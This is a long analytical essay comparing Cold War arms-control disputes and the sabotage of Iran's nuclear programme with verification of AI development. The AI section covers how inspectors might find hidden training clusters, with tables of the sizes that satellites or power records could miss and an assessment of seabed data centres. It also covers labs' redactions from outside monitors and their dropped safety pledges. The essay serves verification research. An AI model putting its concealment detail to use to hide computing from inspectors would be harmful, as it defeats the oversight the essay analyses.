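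Soviet leaders then tried to get something in return for giving up the radar. In November 1987 six senior officials signed a memorandum, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, which the National Security Archive has published. They suggested halting work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States did the same at its new radar at Fylingdales, in Britain. The Soviet Union argued that this radar and another in Greenland were illegal because they stood outside American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising older stations, which the treaty allowed. As a last resort, the officials suggested dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years.

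The United States refused to offer concessions in return for the correction of a violation. In August 1988, the *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* declared that the Krasnoyarsk radar made it impossible to conclude any agreement on strategic weapons or on defence and space, and that stopping construction would not be enough.

A cable from Geneva that September shows how hard it was for either side to give way. In the cable, *Krasnoyarsk and other Favorites*, the American diplomat Edward Ifft (1988) reported that a Soviet negotiator had privately told him the radar was a stupid mistake and that those responsible were dead. The negotiator added that Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, was not to blame and that the solution must not humiliate him. Ifft also reported that some members of the American delegation were gleeful when talks on the radar failed.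 He recommended agreeing on how to tell space-tracking radars from missile-defence radars, which would let Gorbachev save face. The two countries had not agreed on this in 1972, which had made the cover story possible.

In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would take down the radar station without conditions. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), he implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders. That can excuse only part of the delay, since Katayev had written the truth nearly three years earlier and Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum. A senior American official still called the admission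 encouraging and said such candour increased confidence. Demolition began around May 1990.

### How much the radar delayed START

Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991, almost two years after the promise to remove the radar. From August 1988 to September 1989, the United States had formally refused to conclude the treaty, but START was not ready during that time. Talks were also suspended for part of that period while the Bush administration reviewed its policy. A White House paper of June 1989, attached to *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, lists unsettled questions about heavy, mobile and cruise missiles. American agencies disagreed among themselves on many of them.

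A larger obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. The Soviet Union long refused to cut its missiles unless the United States limited its defences. *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, described this demand as apparently the most important obstacle to START. The Reagan administration made the problem worse in 1985 by adopting a "broad" interpretation of the ABM Treaty, under which it could develop and test new kinds of defences. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000), the US Senate did more than Soviet protests to defeat this interpretation.

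Historians differ on when the Soviet Union stopped linking START to missile defence. Podvig dates the change to September 1987, but the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on START places it in September 1989, at the Wyoming meeting where Shevardnadze told the Americans that the radar would be dismantled. The later date fits better with the record of the 1988 talks, where Shevardnadze still called the relationship between the two treaties fundamental. The later date also makes the radar's separate effect hard to measure, because both obstacles were removed at the same time.

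The radar probably delayed START by months at most. It did not prevent the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 while the radar was still standing. It did more harm to SALT II, an earlier agreement limiting long-range weapons. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, in the Los Angeles Times, noted that the Reagan administration often cited the radar as one reason for abandoning that agreement.

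### Why the radar dispute could be settled

The Krasnoyarsk radar, unlike a nuclear test, was a breach that the Soviet Union could reverse. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum from Nitze and Timbie to Shultz, specified that the Soviet Union had to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them, but could keep the power supply and salvage equipment. Rebuilding would then take as long as the 1972 negotiators had intended, which would restore the warning time that the violation had taken away. Satellites could observe the demolition.

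Gorbachev's arrival helped, since he wanted a treaty and had not ordered the radar, but it was not enough. The denials continued for more than four years under him, and he was still concealing Biopreparat when Shevardnadze admitted the Krasnoyarsk breach. Much of the difference is probably that satellites had exposed the radar but could not expose the laboratories. Admitting to a vast programme of banned weapons would also have done the Soviet Union far more harm than admitting to a misplaced radar.

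Both governments had other reasons to settle. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig uses Soviet documents to argue that by 1987 Soviet planners had found cheap ways to defeat American missile defences. This gave their leaders the confidence to reduce missiles without first stopping SDI. In February 1990, two leading senators warned Bush that Congress would not fund the rest of the nuclear modernisation programme without a breakthrough in arms control.

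The treaty on intermediate-range missiles later ended in a dispute that Krepon compares with Krasnoyarsk. The United States cited flight tests to accuse Russia of deploying a cruise missile with a forbidden range, and Russia denied it. This time neither government made the concessions needed to save the treaty. Krepon suspects that the Russian military wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away, and Donald Trump was easily persuaded to leave. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, and Russia followed.

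## Hidden AI projects, undisclosed progress and dropped safety pledges

A secret AI project would be harder to detect than the Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites exposed, but easier than Biopreparat's laboratories, which they could not expose. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses. Both are hard to hide, but nobody can tell from outside what the chips are computing.

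How well a project can be hidden depends mainly on its size, which researchers measure in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

### Finding a hidden data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors might find computing power that a state had not declared. Inspectors would start with chip production, because so few companies are involved. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' circuits. With access to production records, inspectors could count the chips and follow them to their buyers.

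The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

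In principle, the largest hidden cluster could have about a million chips. A real one would almost certainly be far smaller, because a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the missing chips probably have many owners. But the estimate counts a chip as traced once someone has identified its owner, even if nobody knows where the chip is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, and a government could quietly move chips that belong to a known company.

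Analysts could search satellite images for hidden data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 of them can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, an automated classifier spotted every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

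Electricity records can also help inspectors find hidden AI data centres. AI chips run day and night, so a data centre's power use hardly varies, while an office building's falls in the evening. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Inspectors would need help from the local utility, and a government hiding a data centre could forbid the utility to give it.

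Inspectors might find a site that the images missed through building permits, suppliers' sales records, company documents or whistleblowers. But a small site employs fewer people who could talk, and whistleblowers can take a long time to come forward. Vladimir Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat only after the Soviet Union had been violating its treaty for fourteen years.

The size at which a hidden site matters depends on the agreement. Existing proposals would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ depending on the proposal. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach three of these limits if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

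| H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A large plant drawing 100 megawatts or more | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

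A state would need only 1,000 chips and a month to break the lowest limit, but it would struggle to break the highest in secret. Stricter limits are therefore harder to verify, as Coe and Vaynman found for nuclear warheads.

These sizes also apply only if nobody is trying to disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

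### Data centres on the seabed

A state might also try to hide its chips under the sea, where a Chinese company already runs commercial data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) assessed whether a state could train a frontier model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power would not be a serious problem, and seawater would make cooling easier than on land.

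The main obstacle they found was maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour. A technician can often fix the fault by reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fibre, but not inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney for two years, and any that failed stayed off until the company raised the capsule. Fewer than 1% failed, but these were ordinary servers without AI chips. A rich government could install many spares and accept the expense and delay.

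A working underwater cluster would be hard to find. Currents would disperse most of its heat before it reached the surface. Microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, usually inside the host country's territorial waters, and the transformers would sound like ships and wind farms. Its construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables, and analysts can track their movements. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would do better to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians could reach the chips.

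### What a count of chips would miss

Even inspectors who found every large cluster could miss important progress. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If they cut it tenfold, a project that once needed 10,000 chips would need 1,000, and satellite images would no longer show its cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that developers may increasingly train models across many sites with slow connections between them, or on consumer graphics chips, which their count leaves out. Inspectors would then have to find dozens of unremarkable buildings.

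A developer can also make secret progress in a data centre that everyone knows about. Rivals can't detect this progress by satellite, and outsiders usually learn of it only when the developer releases a model or gives an outsider access.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, inside access for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

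The figure is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

However, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A rival or inspector who watched only Anthropic's chips would therefore probably have missed the acceleration. Faster progress also makes secrecy more valuable. If a lab doubles its pace and keeps a model secret for three months, its lead over what the public has seen equals six months of progress at the old pace.

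In August, before METR published these findings, Anthropic said publicly in its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

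The difference mattered because a doubling was a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company would meet the threshold if it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI was plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

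Anthropic's public wording in August was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. But it left out the company's own doubt, which a rival or regulator most needed to know about. METR (2026) had also found in May that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of model use.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive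 information.

Anthropic had withheld details for a similar reason before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a sudden improvement in its Mythos Preview model, quotes the company as saying that the gains came from human research and that the details were "research-sensitive".

This is the transparency–security trade-off in a commercial setting. If a lab proved how fast it was progressing, it might also teach its rivals to progress as fast, which would be bad for its business and, if speed is dangerous, bad for everyone. A lab that only wanted to hide its lead could give the same reason for secrecy, and the public has no way to tell which motive is real.

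METR partly solved this problem by acting much like the neutral monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggest. It saw the evidence, published its conclusion and described what was missing. But Anthropic could decline its requests, and midway through the work the company dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future because it was willing to criticise redactions. For rivals to rely on a monitor, it would need rights that the lab could not withdraw.

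Anthropic does not always use its power to redact. It removed nothing from an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have vetoed publication. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for allowing the November investigation, but wished it had redacted less and urged Congress to subpoena the rest. Letting investigators in exposed Anthropic to criticism that a more secretive lab would have avoided.

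### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if it stopped while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world would be no safer.

In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, describes Anthropic as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She also thinks Anthropic's policies had always neglected everyday harms, such as chatbot errors, in favour of future catastrophes.

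The old promise was potentially a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a lab that cared only about winning would have been reluctant to risk stopping alone. Anthropic now says it would hold back only if others did too. A lab with assurance preferences would say this, but a lab with prisoner's dilemma preferences could say it just as easily, so rivals learn little from it. For the same reason, they learn little from the calls for a slowdown that the heads of several AI companies made in September 2026, which are described in *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They came shortly after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over fears that AI could cause human extinction.

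On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, but the share sale raised over $81 billion, the most in history, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*.

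The word "quietly" is the weakest part of the accusation. Anthropic announced the February change itself, and its August risk report lists later changes to the policy, including a new threshold for automated research. The charge of racing is stronger. Anthropic's February argument answers it only if the other labs would have carried on without Anthropic, and nobody has tested that.

The signatories also wanted different things. They included Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. They could all object to the gap between Anthropic's image and its conduct. They singled it out because it presents itself as a safety company and its rivals do not. A lab that had never promised to pause would have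 given them less to attack. If other labs conclude that safety pledges mainly lead to embarrassment later, they will make fewer of them.

### Pledges at other laboratories

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that share. In April 2025 the company openly revised its safety framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

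Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but missed the deadline. In February 2026, according to an article on the news site ArcaMax, xAI and its parent company SpaceX were competing in a Pentagon contest to produce autonomous drone swarms, although Musk had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people".

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their revisions, in 2025 and 2026 respectively, and pointed to competitors. OpenAI's broken promise on computing power was closer to concealment, because only insiders could see that the team was not getting its share. Rivals therefore depend on insiders to learn about such failures, and labs have sometimes made it harder for insiders to speak. A critical post summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses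 Anthropic of using concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backing off only after OpenAI drew criticism for a similar practice. It also accuses a co-founder of lying about how clear the clauses were.

### Announced changes and hidden ones

In the trust model, openly dropping a promise should damage trust less than secretly breaking it. Suppose that, under heavy competition, 60% of trustworthy labs and 90% of untrustworthy ones would openly drop a burdensome promise. A rival whose trust started at 0.7 would lower it to about 0.61, which is still enough to cooperate. If the lab secretly broke the promise instead, the earlier figures of 20% and 80% might be more accurate, and trust would fall to about 0.37. These percentages are only illustrative, but trustworthy labs should be much less willing to deceive than to change their minds.

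An announcement also gives rivals time to respond, which, like early detection, lowers the trust they need to begin with.

Two Cold War cases broadly fit the idea that abandoning restraint openly does less harm to later cooperation than doing so in secret. The Soviet Union openly ended its moratorium on nuclear tests and signed a test ban within two years. The exposure of its secret biological weapons programme led to inspections, but these never reached the military laboratories. The two cases also differed in how easily each side could check on the other, so openness may explain only part of the difference in outcome.

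The evidence is thinner for AI, where no lab has yet had to decide whether to sign a binding agreement with one that openly dropped a pledge. Anthropic's announcement in February did not stop the heads of rival companies from joining the calls for a slowdown in September, but those calls did not commit them to anything, and antitrust law may limit what they could agree. Critics have also described an announced change as quiet, so a lab cannot count on getting credit for candour.

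Even honest changes erode trust when they accumulate. In the example, a second open withdrawal would reduce trust from 0.61 to about 0.51, barely enough for cooperation without verification. Rivals may also come to doubt voluntary promises in general, even if they do not think anyone has lied. Kennedy drew a similar lesson in 1962, when he said he would never again offer an uninspected moratorium on nuclear testing. An inspected pause among AI labs would require monitors with more access than METR had. Between states, it would require a way to find computing clusters that cannot be told apart from a hospital in satellite images.

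## Sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme

For more than fifteen years Israel, sometimes with the United States, sabotaged and later bombed Iran's nuclear programme while governments negotiated over it and inspectors monitored it. In that time Iran accepted strict limits, the United States withdrew from the agreement that set them, and Iran shut inspectors out of its most important sites.

The dispute centres on uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, an isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share, to less than 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Most of the work of reaching 90% is done at lower levels of enrichment, so uranium at 60% is already close to weapons grade.

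Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful, but has hidden parts of it. An opposition group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders exposed another, under a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, think Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

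### Stuxnet and the first killings

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Around the end of 2009 Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 8,700 centrifuges it had installed there. David Albright and colleagues at an American research group estimated in December 2010 that the worm could explain the loss. These centrifuges often broke anyway, so nobody outside Iran can say exactly how many Stuxnet destroyed.

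Estimates of the time gained also vary. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical. The worm probably slowed the programme's growth but did not stop it. Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew from about 1,200 kilograms in October 2009 to about 2,200 a year later, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching some uranium to 20%. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the attack may even have helped Iran by revealing weaknesses that it could then fix.

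The worm spread beyond its target, and in June 2010 a Belarusian security company found it on a customer's computers in Iran. By autumn, researchers in several countries had concluded that its target was probably Natanz. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged problems with a limited number of centrifuges. The *New York Times* attributed the worm to the United States and Israel in 2012, but neither government has officially confirmed its involvement.

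Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers and wounded another, Fereydoon Abbasi, who later led Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran blamed Israel and the United States, but the US government denied any part in the killings.

Iranian officials also came to suspect the inspectors. In 2012 they suggested that the killers had used information from the IAEA, and Abbasi told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. Iran offered no public proof and continued to admit inspectors to its declared nuclear sites.

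### The 2015 agreement

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in 2012. The talks became more productive after June 2013, when Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to ease the country's isolation. An interim deal followed that November. In July 2015 Iran reached a final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany.

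Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep only about 200 kilograms of it and remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges. These limits increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. It also accepted wider inspections, including continuous monitoring of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

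Five years of sabotage had therefore not prevented an agreement, though it probably had not produced one either. By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as before Stuxnet. Sanctions, which had roughly halved Iran's oil exports, and the United States' new willingness to accept some enrichment on Iranian soil explain the deal better than the loss of 1,000 centrifuges.

Sabotage may also have helped by averting an Israeli air strike that might have closed off negotiations. According to the *New York Times*, American officials involved Israel in the Stuxnet operation partly to dissuade it from bombing Iran. The known killings of nuclear scientists had also stopped by the time serious talks began.

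### The American withdrawal and the attacks of 2020–21

On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. He objected that some of its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. The IAEA had repeatedly found Iran to be within the main limits.

Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's limits for another year after the US withdrew in May 2018. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran then gave up its commitments step by step from May 2019. Its stock of enriched uranium grew from about 120 kilograms in May 2018 to about 1,570 in May 2020, although it enriched only to 4.5% and kept the extra inspections. This all came before the next major known attack on a nuclear site, so the US withdrawal explains it much better than sabotage does.

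In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. That November attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the leader of Iran's earlier nuclear weapons programme. Israel did not officially claim either attack, but Yossi Cohen, who had just retired as head of Mossad, came close to doing so in a television interview in June 2021.

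Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and, unless sanctions relief came quickly, an end to the extra inspections. Rouhani's government opposed the bill. Members had introduced it months earlier, so the killing probably sped up the law without being its original cause. The killing also weakened the Iranians who wanted to wait for Joe Biden, the US president-elect, who had promised to return to the agreement. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and ended the extra inspections on 23 February.

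Talks on restoring the agreement opened in Vienna on 6 April. Five days later another attack cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that repairs could take nine months, but within a week Iran was enriching to 60% for the first time. Rouhani presented this as a direct response to the attack. Sabotage provoked this step more clearly than any other Iran took.

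The attacks also harmed monitoring. In June 2021, an attack on a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged IAEA cameras. Iran suggested that the saboteurs might have exploited the cameras, and refused for months to let the agency replace them. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board had criticised it, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment added under the 2015 agreement. The agency lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from cameras, seals and visits that lets inspectors account for everything. The IAEA says it cannot restore that record for centrifuge production.

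The Vienna talks failed in 2022. Iran wanted, among other things, a guarantee that no future US president would leave the nuclear deal again, which Biden could not give.

### The strikes of June 2025

Trump, back in office, opened new talks with Iran in April 2025. By mid-June Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed and an estimated 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 441 kilograms at up to 60%. Inspectors were monitoring Iran less than they had under the agreement, but far more than they would later. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) describes hundreds of inspections a year, taking more than 1,000 person-days.

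On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel attacked that day, two days before the next round of American–Iranian talks. The United States later joined the attack, and the strikes lasted until 24 June. The dead included Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 attempt on his life.

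The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), two inspectors mistakenly took pages describing the inside of Fordow to Vienna in May and returned them twelve days later. The agency said the pages contained nothing that compromised the site's security. In August, after the United States had bombed Fordow, Iran barred the two inspectors over the mistake.

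Inspectors regained some access, visiting the Bushehr nuclear power station in August, and on 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had suspended, and Iran moved to suspend the Cairo arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The strikes were therefore not the only reason cooperation failed to recover. Even so, by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, though not to the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2025).

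### The 2026 war and the position in December

In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks. Iran was again negotiating with the United States, and on 27 February the IAEA reported that a successful outcome to the talks would help inspections, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Israel and the United States attacked Iran the next day.

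Accounts differ on the extent of strikes on nuclear sites during the war. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report, reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that some sites were hit in the new war, and Iran also maintains this.

Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates a ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war to 18 June. The memorandum left the nuclear programme and sanctions to 60 days of further talks, which failed. The two governments had not agreed on what the memorandum meant for inspections. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it granted inspectors access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had already denied any plan to let them in, according to Reuters' *Iran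 deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, accused the United States of resuming its attacks three weeks after the signing. By early September the two countries were exchanging strikes again. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, notes that new penalties were unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes.

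In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice-President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to focus on domestic matters. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Trump was unlikely either to pursue an agreement or to escalate. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that diplomacy remained possible but that Iran did not trust the United States.

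The table shows the programme before and after each step. Stockpiles are approximate and count only the weight of the uranium.

| Date | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009, before most Stuxnet damage | 5% | 1,200 kg | Declared nuclear sites |
| October 2010, after it | 20% | 2,200 kg | Declared nuclear sites |
| November 2013, before the interim deal | 20% | 5,000 kg as gas, plus other forms | Declared nuclear sites |
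| May 2018, at the US withdrawal | 3.67% | 120 kg | Widest, including centrifuge workshops |
| May 2020, before the Natanz explosion | 4.5% | 1,570 kg | Still wide |
| May 2021, after the second Natanz attack | 60% | 3,240 kg | Extra inspections ended |
| 12 June 2025, before the strikes | 60% | 9,875 kg | Declared nuclear sites, but not centrifuge workshops |
| November 2025, after the strikes | Unknown | Unverified | Many undamaged sites, no bombed ones |
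| November 2026, during the renewed conflict | Unknown | Unverified | Only Bushehr in the latest quarter |

### Time gained and sites lost from view

Defenders of sabotage can point to the delays it caused. Stuxnet and the Natanz attacks destroyed centrifuges, and the 2025 strikes destroyed far more, nearly 22,000 by the estimate in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iran still has no known nuclear weapon. It also kept negotiating after the first years of sabotage and after the April 2021 attack, and it signed the memorandum after months of open war.

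The delay from sabotage is useful mainly if something else happens during it. After Stuxnet, governments used the time to tighten sanctions and then to negotiate. In 2021, Iran responded to the damage at Natanz by enriching uranium to a higher level before it could have finished the repairs. The 2026 memorandum shows that force did not end diplomacy, but the memorandum postponed the nuclear questions and did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites.

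The 2025 strikes also destroyed the enrichment plants, which were the easiest part of the programme to monitor because they were large and inspectors visited them often. The uranium is much easier to hide. Rauf calculates that the 441 kilograms enriched to 60% would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long. With further enrichment it would be enough for about ten weapons, and Dawn reports that the IAEA and Western powers believe most of it survived. Much of it may be in tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody outside Iran can confirm that. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

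Critics are only partly right that attacks drove the programme underground. Iran had started building Fordow inside a mountain before Stuxnet, but after the 2020 explosion it announced that it would replace the lost assembly hall with one in the mountains near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names the tunnels there, at Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge programme.

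### Covert sabotage, open attack and a broken agreement

Covert sabotage did the least damage to cooperation, at least before 2015. Iran already regarded Israel and the United States as enemies, so it probably learned little about their intentions from Stuxnet, much as ordinary spying reveals little in the trust model. Because neither government admitted responsibility, Iranian leaders could also negotiate without appearing to give in to an attack. Sabotage did more harm in 2020 and 2021, when Iran no longer had a working agreement to protect and the attacks gave its hardliners an argument for measures they already wanted.

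The American withdrawal from the agreement had a larger effect on the programme than the sabotage did. It removed Iran's main reason to keep its stock of enriched uranium small, and the stock had grown about thirteenfold before the sabotage resumed. The withdrawal also made any later American promise less credible. Iran had complied with the agreement, so its leaders could reasonably conclude that compliance would not secure lasting relief from sanctions. Biden wanted to return to the deal, which suggests that a new government can repair some of the harm, but not that it can bind its successor.

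Open attacks did the most immediate damage to inspections. Inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants within days of the June 2025 strikes, whereas they had kept it after Stuxnet. The strikes also came during negotiations, as did those of February 2026. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told its board that "once again, aggression followed diplomacy". A government that has been attacked twice during negotiations will find an invitation to talk less reassuring.

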